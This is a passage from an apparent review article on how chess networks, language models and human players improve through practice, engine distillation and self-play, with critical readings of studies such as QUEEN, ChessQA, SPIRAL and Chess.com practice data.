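| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2318 | 95.9% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2713 | 99.8% |

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against programs. Ruoss and colleagues describe the higher rating as grandmaster level. The two ratings may not be comparable because people and programs rarely play each other. People also tend to resign when they are losing, while programs play on and give the network chances to go wrong. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more often. The higher rating therefore supports a claim of grandmaster-level play only in fast games against people on one site.

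The network also had a little help from Stockfish during play. It had no record of its previous moves, so in won positions it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them. When it gave each of its five best moves more than a 99 per cent chance of winning, the researchers checked this with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation confirmed it, used Stockfish to choose among the five.

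The network's strength came from Stockfish's judgements rather than from the games. Its positions came from ordinary Lichess users' games, as Zhang's did, yet even the version with 9 million weights was rated about 500 points above Zhang's models, which were more than five times its size. The comparison isn't exact, because Ruoss's network is given the board position and Zhang's models have to infer it from the moves. But a vote among players rated 1500 would not reach 2300 if they all made the same mistakes, and Stockfish's search can find moves that all of them miss.

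Networks also did better with more informative labels. In a smaller experiment, they solved 65.7 per cent of puzzles when trained only on Stockfish's best move in each position, and 83.3 per cent when trained on its evaluation of every legal move. Most of this difference seems to come from the second method having about 30 times as many examples. Memorisation explains little, since only 1.3 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

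Ruoss's network learned by distillation, as in AlphaGo Zero, but its teacher was a fixed version of Stockfish that did not improve. The network stayed 414 rating points below Stockfish, a gap at which it would score about 8 per cent against it. Ruoss and colleagues say that their method is unlikely to produce a player much stronger than its teacher. The method also relied indirectly on practice, because Stockfish's own network had learned partly from self-play games.

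### What general language models understood

The models that play well from game records can't explain their moves, and a rating does not reveal which parts of chess a general language model has learned. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, wrote 3,500 questions in five groups, in roughly the order in which people learn the game:

| Group | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Rules | List every legal move in this position |
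| Patterns | Find a pin or a fork |
| Short tactics | Find the first move of a puzzle |
| Judgement | Choose how far ahead White is from five options |
| Comments | Pick the one of four comments that fits the position |

They tested 15 models without tools, some of them both with and without long written reasoning before the answer. The best, GPT-5 with reasoning, scored 79.3 per cent overall. It answered 97 per cent of the questions about rules correctly but only 40 per cent of those about judgement, where guessing would give 20 per cent. On average, the models did worst on short tactics, scoring 17.4 per cent.

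Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.7 percentage points among the models tested with and without it. GPT-5 scored 44 per cent without it. Written reasoning lets a model try a move, consider the reply and revise its choice, which is a slow form of search. GPT-5 with reasoning wrote about 9,100 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) per question. Companies also train such reasoning by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers they can check, so these scores no longer measure what a model learns from text alone. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

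Wen and colleagues examined GPT-5's wrong answers and found that it sometimes misread the board, for example by putting a knight on the wrong square or inventing a piece. Scores improved significantly when the question also listed where each piece stood. ChessQA gives most positions in a compact code for the board, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was given the full record of moves and solved two thirds of its puzzles, including the follow-up moves. The puzzles differed, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they fit Dynomight's finding with GPT-4o that a language model plays chess best when the question looks like the game records it learned from.

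## Giving language models practice at chess and other games, 2025 and 2026

The models in the previous section learned chess without playing it. From 2025, several groups also had language models practice. The models chose moves, a chess program evaluated them, and training made the better moves more likely.

### Practice on puzzles

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three openly available models with 3 to 8 billion weights each, two from the Qwen2.5 family and one Llama 3.1 model, on about 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. For each position, the model received a compact code for the board and a list of legal moves, wrote out its reasoning and then named a move.

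They tried two rewards. The sparse reward was 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for any other move. The dense reward was the player's chance of winning after the move, as estimated by the largest network that Ruoss and colleagues had trained on Stockfish's evaluations. A move nearly as good as the solution therefore received nearly the same reward.

The training method samples a group of answers to the same position and compares them with one another:

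advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model plays Black against the early queen attack and writes eight answers. Five push the g-pawn, three defend the e-pawn with the queen, and none finds the knight move. Under the sparse reward, all eight earn 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Suppose the dense reward gives 0.14 to the pawn push and 0.45 to the queen move. The average is then 0.26 and the standard deviation 0.15, so each queen move has an advantage of about 1.3 and each pawn push about −0.8. The model shifts towards the queen move, which saves the rook but is not the best move.

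The dense reward usually worked better, and two of the three models learned nothing from the sparse one. But every model stopped improving once it solved 25 to 30 per cent of the test puzzles. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had solved two thirds of the puzzles in Ruoss's tests, although it is probably much larger than these models and was given the moves of the whole game.

To look for the cause, Hwang and colleagues trained two of the models on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning by o3, a stronger OpenAI model, before the practice began. The models then wrote more thorough analyses but stopped improving at the same level, and Llama did worse than it had without the examples. The researchers also tested what the models knew before any training. None of them ever gave the correct position that results from playing one to five moves from a given position. The versions that could follow instructions picked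 the better of two moves 52 to 54 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would.

Hwang's team concluded that the models had been trained on too little text about chess, and that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies knowledge a model already has. The position test is strict, because the code for a position also records castling rights and move counts, and one wrong character makes the answer wrong. The team's explanation also applies only to small models, since GPT-5 correctly answered nearly all the ChessQA questions about the rules.

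### Making the model try other moves

Besides lacking knowledge, a model may never try the best move. In the example above, it never tried the knight move, so no reward could teach it that the move was good. In *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by changing the list of moves in the prompt. If none of the model's eight answers was Stockfish's first choice, they removed the moves it had tried from the list and asked again, up to four times in all. In the example, the second prompt would leave out the pawn push and the queen move, so the model would have to consider other moves.

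They also made the models write each move as a starting square and a destination. Hwang's team had used a notation that marks checks and checkmates with a symbol. Puzzle solutions often begin with a check, so the list of legal moves had contained hints.

Zhang's team trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights and tested them on 10,000 new puzzles. Deleting the tried moves raised accuracy for both, and the smaller model with this method was more accurate than the larger one without it. The models also chose better moves in full games against Stockfish on its weakest setting. Neither model was trained on more text about chess, so the gains came from practice that made better use of the same knowledge.

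The kind of practice affected what the models learned. One version trained on a fixed set of 100,000 positions, and another on positions from its own games against the weak Stockfish. The first was better at solving puzzles, while the second was better at playing whole games. Puzzles are designed to have a winning move, but in most positions of a real game the player has to find a reasonable move with no guarantee that a winning one exists.

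### Explained solutions before practice

In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing knowledge first. Stockfish found the winning line in each puzzle, and Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, explained it in four to ten sentences. The prompt told Gemini to reason as if it hadn't been given the answer, so that the text would show how to find the move instead of justifying it. They also gave Gemini the puzzle's theme, such as a fork or a pin, and its difficulty.

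Tang's team used about 40,000 of these explanations to train a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, which had solved almost no puzzles before. They chose the puzzles so that rare themes appeared often enough for the model to learn them. The model then practised on another 40,000 puzzles with a sparse reward, the kind that had failed for two of Hwang's three models. The team argue that a sparse reward works only if the model already finds the solution sometimes.

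| Model | Share of 900 test puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, without Stockfish's help | 40.8% |
| After reading explained solutions | 40.9% |
| After reading and then practising | 48.1% |
| GPT-5 | 76.7% |

Here the model reached most of its final score by reading, and practice added about seven points. With practice, the score on the easiest puzzles rose from 51 to 65 per cent, but on the hardest it fell from 26 to 22, a difference of only four puzzles. The finished model, C1, used about 180 tokens per puzzle, while GPT-5 used about 12,000.

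Tang and colleagues and Hwang's team both gave their models written reasoning before practice, with opposite results. Tang's team used forty times as many examples, and each example followed a line Stockfish had calculated. The experiments also used different Qwen models and different test puzzles, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered most.

C1 turned out to be a puzzle solver and little else. In the tests of complete games described below, it lost all 32.

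### Search outside and inside a language model

C1's few sentences cover only a handful of lines of play. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, taught a model to search systematically. They trained a network of 2.7 billion weights from scratch on text with almost no ordinary prose, which described positions in chess, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, Connect Four and Hex. Given a position, the model lists the best moves with the chance of winning after each, and it can write out the board that a move leads to. For chess, the winning chances in the training data came from Stockfish.

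In external search, a separate program runs a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's and uses the model for everything else. AlphaZero's search had the rules built in, but this one relies on the model to determine the legal moves, the resulting board and whether the game is over. If the model's answer breaks the required format, the search avoids that branch from then on. The researchers reported grandmaster-level chess from a search that considered about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, while traditional programs examine up to millions of positions.

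Internal search needs no outside program. The team trained the model on search trees written out as text, up to three moves deep with up to five options at each step. Given a position, the model writes its own tree, carries the results back to the starting position and picks a move. In one example, the model initially favours the wrong move, but its written search finds the only winning one. The model's play improved steadily as the team let it write larger trees.

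Schultz and colleagues also removed a weakness of Ruoss's network, which needed Stockfish's help to finish won games. They trained their model to output Stockfish's chosen move as well as the values, so it could choose between several winning moves by itself. The model never practised, and both the values and the search trees it learned from came from programs that already played the games well.

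### QUEEN: a chess network joined to a language model

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, wanted a program that could play well and explain its moves in plain English. Their model, QUEEN, joins two existing networks. One comes from Leela Chess Zero, the open-source program that followed AlphaZero, and has 240 million weights. The other is SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion weights and little knowledge of chess. A language model normally uses only the text so far, so the researchers added layers that let SmolLM3 also use what the Leela network has computed about each of the 64 squares.

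They first trained only these connecting layers, along with new symbols for the squares and pieces. The model answered questions such as which pieces stand on a given file or can give check, first about the current position and then about the position after up to eight further moves. By the end it answered between 96 and almost 100 per cent of new questions correctly. Hwang's models had failed a similar test completely, but QUEEN could use a strong chess network.

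The model still had to learn what an explanation looks like, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, write explanations for 15,000 positions, which cost about $650. They kept the 8,602 explanations whose recommended move was legal and, according to Stockfish, not a mistake, and trained the model on them. After this training, the model had an estimated rating of 1782 and still sometimes recommended illegal moves.

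### One round of training

Seven rounds of further training followed, each with the same four steps.

The round begins with about 400,000 positions. About 210,000 come from games between people on Lichess and 115,000 from Lichess puzzles. The rest come from 6,250 games that the current model plays against Stockfish, whose strength varies from game to game. The researchers keep every position from these games in which the player to move made a mistake, and an eighth of the others.

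In the search that follows, the model explains each position and names three promising moves. For example, if Black faces the early queen attack again, the model might name the knight move, the queen move and the push of the g-pawn. The training software plays each move, and the model explains the three resulting positions from White's side. After the pawn push, it may write that the queen takes the e-pawn with check and then wins the rook. If the model goes wrong in one of the new positions, the process starts again from there, up to five times. The aim is to find positions that the model misjudges even though it understands what comes next. Deliberate practice, as Ericsson defined it, also requires tasks at the edge of the learner's ability.

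A third language model, Qwen3.8-27B, then combines the three explanations into a single explanation of the original position, with instructions to add nothing new. For example, the combined text might recommend the knight move because it defends the pawn, and warn that pushing the g-pawn loses a rook.

Finally, the researchers compare the line of play in the combined explanation with the one in the model's first attempt. They discard the new explanation if Stockfish rates the old move higher at the point where the two lines first differ. About 250,000 explanations usually remain, and the model trains on them. When it is next given such a position, it should warn about the rook immediately, without examining each reply separately.

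This is distillation from search, as in AlphaGo Zero, except that QUEEN learns from explanations instead of move probabilities.

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after round | 1782 | 2024 | 2187 | 2346 | 2539 | 2434 | 2559 | 2697 |

### How far to trust the ratings

Each rating rests on 32 games, four against each of eight chess programs, and every game began with one of two standard openings. The researchers could not afford many games because a single one with GPT-5.6 Sol could cost more than 15 dollars. By the Elo formula, ignoring draws, 32 games against these opponents can measure a rating near 2700 only to within about 160 points either way. Chance alone could therefore explain the fall in round five, but it could not plausibly explain the whole rise of 915 points.

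Other models received these ratings on the same test. The median grandmaster's rating is for fast games on Lichess, and the test used known ratings of Leela networks to put the models on roughly that scale.

| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network alone | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster on Lichess | 2730 |
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |
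| C1 | 514 |

Bhaskar and colleagues say that QUEEN plays like a typical grandmaster. Novaknown objects in a news article, *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026), that QUEEN played no games against people and that its rating depends on a scale set by relatives of its own chess network. The scale matters little for comparing models within the table, because they all met the same opponents, but it matters more for comparing QUEEN with grandmasters. Ruoss's largest network had been rated about 600 points higher against people than against programs, so a rating earned against one group of opponents may be hundreds of points off against another.

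The rating of 514 is a floor. Any model that lost all 32 games received it, and its real strength could be much lower.

### What produced QUEEN's strength

To find out what the Leela network contributed, the researchers built a version that read a list of piece positions instead and went through the same question training. A second version kept the network but skipped the question training. Because the seven rounds take a lot of computation, they tested both versions before the first round, when the full model was rated 1782.

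| Version before round one | Rating | Tactical puzzles where the first move was no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without the Leela network | 514 | 9.7% |
| Without the question training | 514 | 1.3% |

Novaknown compares the 514 with QUEEN's final rating and reports a loss of 2,183 points. It should be compared with 1782, for a loss of at least 1,268. Nobody has tested whether the version without Leela would have recovered with seven rounds of training. Its failure is consistent with Hwang's view that small language models have read too little about chess to build strong play on it.

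QUEEN's seven rounds were not self-play, because it never played a copy of itself. Self-play contributed indirectly, through Leela's network, which had learned from it. QUEEN's chess network was already close to superhuman. About four in five of the starting positions came from people's games or puzzles, and the rest came from games against Stockfish. Stockfish also identified the mistakes, supplied a good move when all three of the model's suggestions were bad, corrected the numerical evaluation in each explanation and determined which explanations were kept. AlphaZero had no such teacher.

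The text from GPT-5.6 Sol mattered less than the engines. In another version, the researchers replaced Sol's explanations with ones that a program assembled from fixed phrases, using Stockfish's old handwritten scoring rules. That version started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 for the original at the same stage. The gap is small enough to be chance, but doing without a strong language model's prose clearly did not hurt the results.

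QUEEN still had to learn to use the network's knowledge. Its rating rose by more than 900 points, and the researchers do not report any change to the Leela network. QUEEN ended 290 points below the network, so it would score about 16 per cent against it. Bhaskar's team attributes the gap to the difficulty of expressing in words what the network knows.

They also checked whether QUEEN simply copies Leela's choice and then invents reasons for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose Leela's move 46 per cent of the time. They take this as evidence that QUEEN evaluates moves independently, but an imperfect copy of Leela would differ from it about as often when several moves are almost equally good.

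QUEEN's advantage over the general models is mostly in the first move.

| Model | First move no mistake | Whole line without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% |

On 1,000 tactical puzzles, when QUEEN's first move was sound, the rest of its line was sound about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for Gemini. The Leela network receives only the current position, so QUEEN has to work out the later positions itself. QUEEN's lines may also be longer than Gemini's, which would give it more chances to go wrong.

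GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations from 1 to 5. QUEEN and Sol both scored 3.51 for covering the important alternatives, but QUEEN scored 2.76 to Sol's 3.61 for using chess ideas correctly. Sol's own answers were among those it graded, which could have favoured it. Bhaskar's team still accept the weakness and suggest a cause. If the model describes a fork that isn't on the board, the combined explanation may repeat it, and the next round then trains the model on the error. Stockfish checks the moves, but there is no check on the explanations, so they are less reliable for a human reader.

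### How well general models play in 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol are general models that reason at length before each move, and their ratings estimate how well such models play chess without an engine. The ratings differ by 130 points, but 32 games are too few to show which model is stronger. Both ratings are well above GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating of about 1755, though that was measured on another scale and against other programs.

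Much of the apparent progress could be due to the choice of rating scale. In April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first among 265 entries on a chess leaderboard for reasoning models, with a rating of 1869. That is more than 300 points below the estimate from the QUEEN tests. The median FIDE master, two titles below grandmaster, is rated 2470 on the QUEEN scale. The best general model in those tests would score about 18 per cent against such a player. OpenAI and Google have since released the stronger GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

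*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each of several newer models an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of the game that AlphaStar learned. The models could run practice games and revise their programs in between. GPT-6 Astra's programs had the best results, but they won only 7 per cent of their games against the three strongest human-written programs.

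The number of practice games against strong opponents predicted a model's score better than anything else McPheeters measured. Practice may not have caused the better scores, because a more capable model may also produce a working program sooner and so have more time to test it. As in ARC-AGI-3, the models' weights did not change, so a model could keep what it learned from the games only in the program it wrote.

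### Whether practice at games improves other reasoning

Some researchers use games mainly as practice for other tasks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by self-play, without an engine or human games. One model played both sides in tic-tac-toe, a poker game with three cards and a simple negotiation game, and its reward depended only on the result.

In many games one side has an advantage, so a model could be rewarded for that advantage rather than for good play. Liu and colleagues therefore subtracted each side's average result from its rewards. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, then a win earns the first player 0.6 and the second player 1.4. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out any reasoning after about 200 training steps.

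The researchers then gave the models eight tests, mostly of mathematics, that were not part of the training. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights trained to continue text but not to answer questions. A larger Qwen model played the 25,000 games used for the comparison with copying.

| Training | Average score on eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Copying poker games | 37.4% |
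| Copying all three games | 39.7% |
| Self-play at poker | 43.4% |
| Self-play at all three games | 44.5% |

Copying a stronger player's games helped, but self-play helped almost twice as much and also worked better than training against fixed opponents. A Qwen model twice the size made a similar gain of about ten points, but Llama 3.1, which could already answer questions, gained only two.

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, used self-play to train search programs rather than the language model, with a separate program for each of four small board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. They turned the programs' searches into about 15,600 written examples. Most explained a decision by giving the chosen move, an alternative and a likely reply, and the rest asked questions about the board.

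Training a model to reproduce this text raised its scores at first, but they fell as training went on. A second method worked better. The model wrote its own answer without seeing the explanation, and a fixed teacher model that could see the explanation estimated how likely each next word should be. Training moved the first model towards the teacher's estimates. The control used the same method with examples from a simple rule-based program that did no searching.

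| Model | Before training | Control | Search examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1% | 33.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 48.3% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, with long reasoning | 74.9% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 19.3% | 19.2% |

The scores are averages over six mathematics tests. Of the 12.5 points the smallest Qwen model gained, the control accounts for 9.8 and the searches for 2.7. The other models gained little or nothing from either kind of example. The smallest Qwen model also improved at 15 games that were not in its training. It won 45 per cent of its games after training on the search examples, compared with 35 per cent after training on the control and 15 per cent before training. Many of the reported win rates are multiples of 5 per cent, as they would be if each model had played about 20 games. If so, the model won two more games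 after training on the search examples than after training on the control.

Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 32.4 per cent on six mathematics tests in Liu's project and 24.1 per cent on the same tests in Molfetta's. The two teams must have asked the questions or scored the answers differently. This 8-point difference is two thirds of the gain that Molfetta and colleagues report, so part of that gain may come from the model learning to present its answers in the expected form.

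This could also explain why both projects found the largest gains in models that had not yet learned to answer questions. It is probably only part of the explanation, because Liu's team found that a model already trained to reason about mathematics still improved after self-play. More varied games may also help. When Molfetta's team drew their examples from 50 versions of five games, with the same amount of training, the smallest Qwen model's mathematics average rose to 39.2. But their control came from the same four games as the search examples, so the experiment didn't test whether practice on checkable problems other than games would have helped as much.

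## Online players and players trained with engines: human evidence from 2022 to 2026

Online chess players can play games, solve puzzles and study explained positions, much as the language models in the previous section did. Chess websites log what each player does and when, so researchers no longer have to rely on players' memories of how much they studied. Several recent studies use these logs to compare kinds of practice. Others look at whether people improve when they practise with machines or are taught by them.

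### What 44,213 Chess.com players did with their time

*Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (*Psychological Science*, June 2026) tracked 44,213 Chess.com players through time-stamped records of their activity and performance. It compared playing games with activities close to deliberate practice, the effortful, corrected exercise that Ericsson described. The players spent more than 90 per cent of their time on games, but activities close to deliberate practice were associated with 3.61 times as much improvement as games for the same amount of time. Some of these activities worked better than others.

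Suppose a player gains 1 rating point per hour of games and 3.61 per hour of practice, and spends nine hours out of ten on games. In ten hours she gains 9 points from games and 3.61 from practice. Practice takes a tenth of her time and produces 29 per cent of her improvement, with the rest coming from games. If she divided the ten hours equally, she would gain about 23 points instead of 12.6.

That prediction assumes that the fifth hour of practice helps as much as the first. The players in the study practised little, so the ratio mainly describes small amounts of practice. Practice may also work partly because of the games played alongside it. Someone who has just learned a pattern from a puzzle needs games in which to recognise it, so the ratio can't be used to predict how a player who only solved puzzles would do.

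The larger problem is that the players chose their own activities. A player who has decided to get better may solve puzzles on the site, but also read a book, join a club and concentrate harder during games. The site records only the puzzles, so all her improvement is attributed to them. Another player may spend hundreds of hours on fast games on the train without caring about her rating. The researchers used multilevel models, which account for repeated measurements of the same person. These models can adjust for some people always improving faster than others, but they have more trouble with changes in one person's enthusiasm. A player on a winning streak may start taking lessons because she is improving.

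These data avoid the memory errors in the surveys of chess masters, but the results are still affected by players choosing how they train. A website could remove much of this effect by giving free lessons to a random half of its new members and comparing the two halves a few months later.

### Lessons, game reviews and paying members

TarjeiJS, in *New Study Reveals How To Best Improve On Chess.com*, reports an analysis by four Stanford University students of 96,000 established users between March and October 2024. Users who mixed playing with other activities gained significantly more than those who only played. The table gives the rating points the students credited separately to lessons, which teach an idea, and to game reviews, in which the site's software points out mistakes in a finished game. It also shows how much more paying members gained than free users.

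| Rating | Game reviews | Lessons | Paying members' extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–500 | – | up to 53 | 49 |
| 500–1000 | 31 | 41 | 45 |
| 1000–1600 | 20 | 28 | 33 |

In the first four months after reaching a stable rating, beginners gained most from lessons. In the two middle groups, game reviews helped early on and lessons became more useful later. Players above 1600 improved least, and the apparent benefit of lessons for them was not statistically significant. The result for beginners fits De Bruin's experiment, in which students who had never played learned little from seeing correct moves until they had to explain them. A beginner shown a list of her mistakes may not know why they were mistakes.

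The data don't support the students' conclusion that subscribing "results in significant rating improvement". People who pay for a chess site are probably those who most want to improve, and they may well have improved faster even without paying. Because full access to the lessons comes with a subscription, the same objection applies to the gains credited to lessons. Chess.com, which published this account, sells the subscriptions. Even taken at face value, the effects are modest. A 49-point lead over an opponent means an expected score of 57 points in 100 games.

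### Well-matched opponents, thinking time and variety

Self-play automatically gives a program an opponent of its own strength, and Pollack and Blair found that their backgammon network learned better this way than from fixed opponents. In *Practice Structure Predicts Skill Growth in Online Chess*, Meireles, Mendes-Neves and Mendes-Moreira looked for a similar effect in people. They studied 826 Lichess members who had played rated games at slow time limits for at least 18 months between 2013 and 2015. They counted a game as well matched if the Elo formula gave the player a 35 to 65 per cent chance of winning, which is a rating gap of at most about 108 points.

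The researchers labelled the top quarter of players "fast learners" and tried to predict who they were. Their predictions were only slightly better than guessing when based on how often people played, how they spaced their sessions and how well matched their games were. The better of two models scored 0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Measures taken from the moves raised the best score to 0.78. In that model, players with more well-matched games were less likely to be fast learners.

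Meireles and colleagues nevertheless argue that good matching helps indirectly. The best predictor of fast learning was tactical efficiency, a measure based on how many moves a player needed to reach a 70 per cent chance of winning in games they won. Players with more well-matched games had higher tactical efficiency, and practice conditions, chiefly matching, explained 53 per cent of its variance.

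But the researchers used the rating gap between the two players both to adjust the number of moves and to decide whether a game was well matched, so the two measures could be related through arithmetic alone. The score that defined fast learners has a similar flaw. It added a player's position in the rating distribution to their rate of improvement, so some "fast learners" may have been strong already. Lichess also pairs people of similar rating by default, which leaves few badly matched players to compare.

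Schut, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking*, tested two ideas from AI research on 1,873 Lichess players, each with hundreds or thousands of games. Players tended to improve more if they spent more time planning their moves or met a wider variety of opening positions. In machine learning, search corresponds to planning, and dice or added randomness provide the variety. Here too, the players chose how they played, and those who think longer may also be more serious about chess in other ways that help them improve.

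### Chess computers as practice partners

Before chess websites, a player who wanted practice needed another person at the board. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied what happened when people could buy a machine to play against instead. They argue that books teach general principles and typical plans, but a small departure from a printed position can call for a completely different move. To learn to deal with such departures, a player needs an opponent who replies, and suitable opponents are scarce.

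Companies began selling chess computers in Western Europe in 1977. Soviet players could not get them, because of microchip shortages according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Mastering the Game*, and the machines spread there only after 1989. Whether players could practise with a computer therefore depended on events outside their control. Gaessler and Piezunka's working paper used 1.6 million tournament games by more than 50,000 players from 1970 to 2000. It compared changes in the two regions over the same years, so that anything helping players everywhere, such as better books, would cancel out.

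Western European players improved after 1977 compared with Soviet players, and Soviet players began to catch up after 1989. In a summary of the published article, Gaessler and Piezunka report the same conclusion from a smaller sample of over 20,000 players and 500,000 games.

Several details suggest that computers helped Soviet players improve, although much else changed for them around 1989, including how easily they could travel to tournaments abroad. Because of a technical limitation, early machines were better opponents for someone playing White, and players improved more with White than with Black, which travel or books would be unlikely to cause. Only players weaker than the machines then on sale gained from them. Players in areas with few chess events gained more than those with plenty of human opponents nearby. Players with access to computers also entered fewer tournaments, probably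 because they had been using some tournaments for practice.

The strength result differs from self-play, where the learner always plays an opponent of its own strength. A person can learn from a much stronger machine, but Pollack and Blair's network at first improved very slowly against a strong opponent. People have other knowledge to draw on and can read about what went wrong.

Gaessler and Piezunka also found that players with access to computers became less successful at exploiting their human opponents' blunders. Computers don't lose concentration, so these players had less practice at spotting sudden mistakes. For example, someone who has tried the early queen attack only against a computer that always defends with the knight has never had to find the queen capture that wins a rook. The self-trained agents in Overcooked had a similar problem, since their training partners never behaved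 like people. The problem is smaller in chess, because a player who misses an opponent's blunder still has a playable game.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

The computers of the 1980s were mainly practice partners. AlphaGo and its successors played better than any human, so professionals could also study their moves. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have chosen, and rated the human's decision higher the closer the two estimates were. The calculations involved 58 billion alternative game patterns, about 10,000 for each move.

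Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unplayed moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies.

This study compares different periods and has no control group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes in training may have contributed. The measure also favours players who imitate a program, since a professional who memorises its preferred opening moves will score well even without understanding them. But the program plays better than people, so its judgement is better evidence than another professional's.

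Backgammon experts had similarly given up slotting after TD-Gammon rated another play higher. In both games, experts had learned much of what they knew from one another, and programs that practised against themselves found good moves that the experts had neglected.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's positions

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, something that AlphaZero had learned and they had not.

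AlphaZero has no explanations to offer, but its network turns each position into thousands of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that might correspond to an idea, or concept. They took a position in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play and rejected another, and looked for a set of weights, v, with this property:

v · z⁺(t) > v · z⁻(t) for every move t

Here z⁺(t) is the network's list of numbers t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is the list at the same point in the rejected line. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Many sets of weights could satisfy this, so the researchers chose the set with the smallest total size, which makes most of the weights zero. If the preferred line led to more active pieces, for example, the weights might pick out the numbers that track piece activity. When AlphaZero preferred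 a line because it avoided something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

The method produced many candidate concepts, and the researchers kept only those they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They used a version that rarely chose the finished program's moves in positions showing the concept, trained it to copy those moves in some of the positions, and tested it on others. Requiring that the earlier version rarely choose these moves before training removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because these did not fit AlphaZero's games better than they fitted human games.

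Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, with four positions for each. They first chose moves. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's moves and the lines it had calculated, but without a description of the concept. Finally, they tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
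| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defences of Black's king, so several moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice would lose.

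All four grandmasters improved, but the evidence that they learned the concepts is weak. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their own counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes the gain less than three standard errors instead of seven. The new positions may also have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to expect strange moves, a possibility the researchers raise. A fifth grandmaster who studied AlphaZero positions unrelated to the concepts would have helped to test this. The experiment also didn't test whether the four remembered the ideas later or used them in games.

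### Early promise and the best players in the world

Those four grandmasters were already at the top, and studies of ordinary website members give little evidence of how players get there. Güllich, Barth, Hambrick and Macnamara (2025) reviewed data on 34,839 leading adult athletes, scientists, musicians and chess players in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*. Hambrick and Macnamara had been Ericsson's main opponents in the dispute over deliberate practice.

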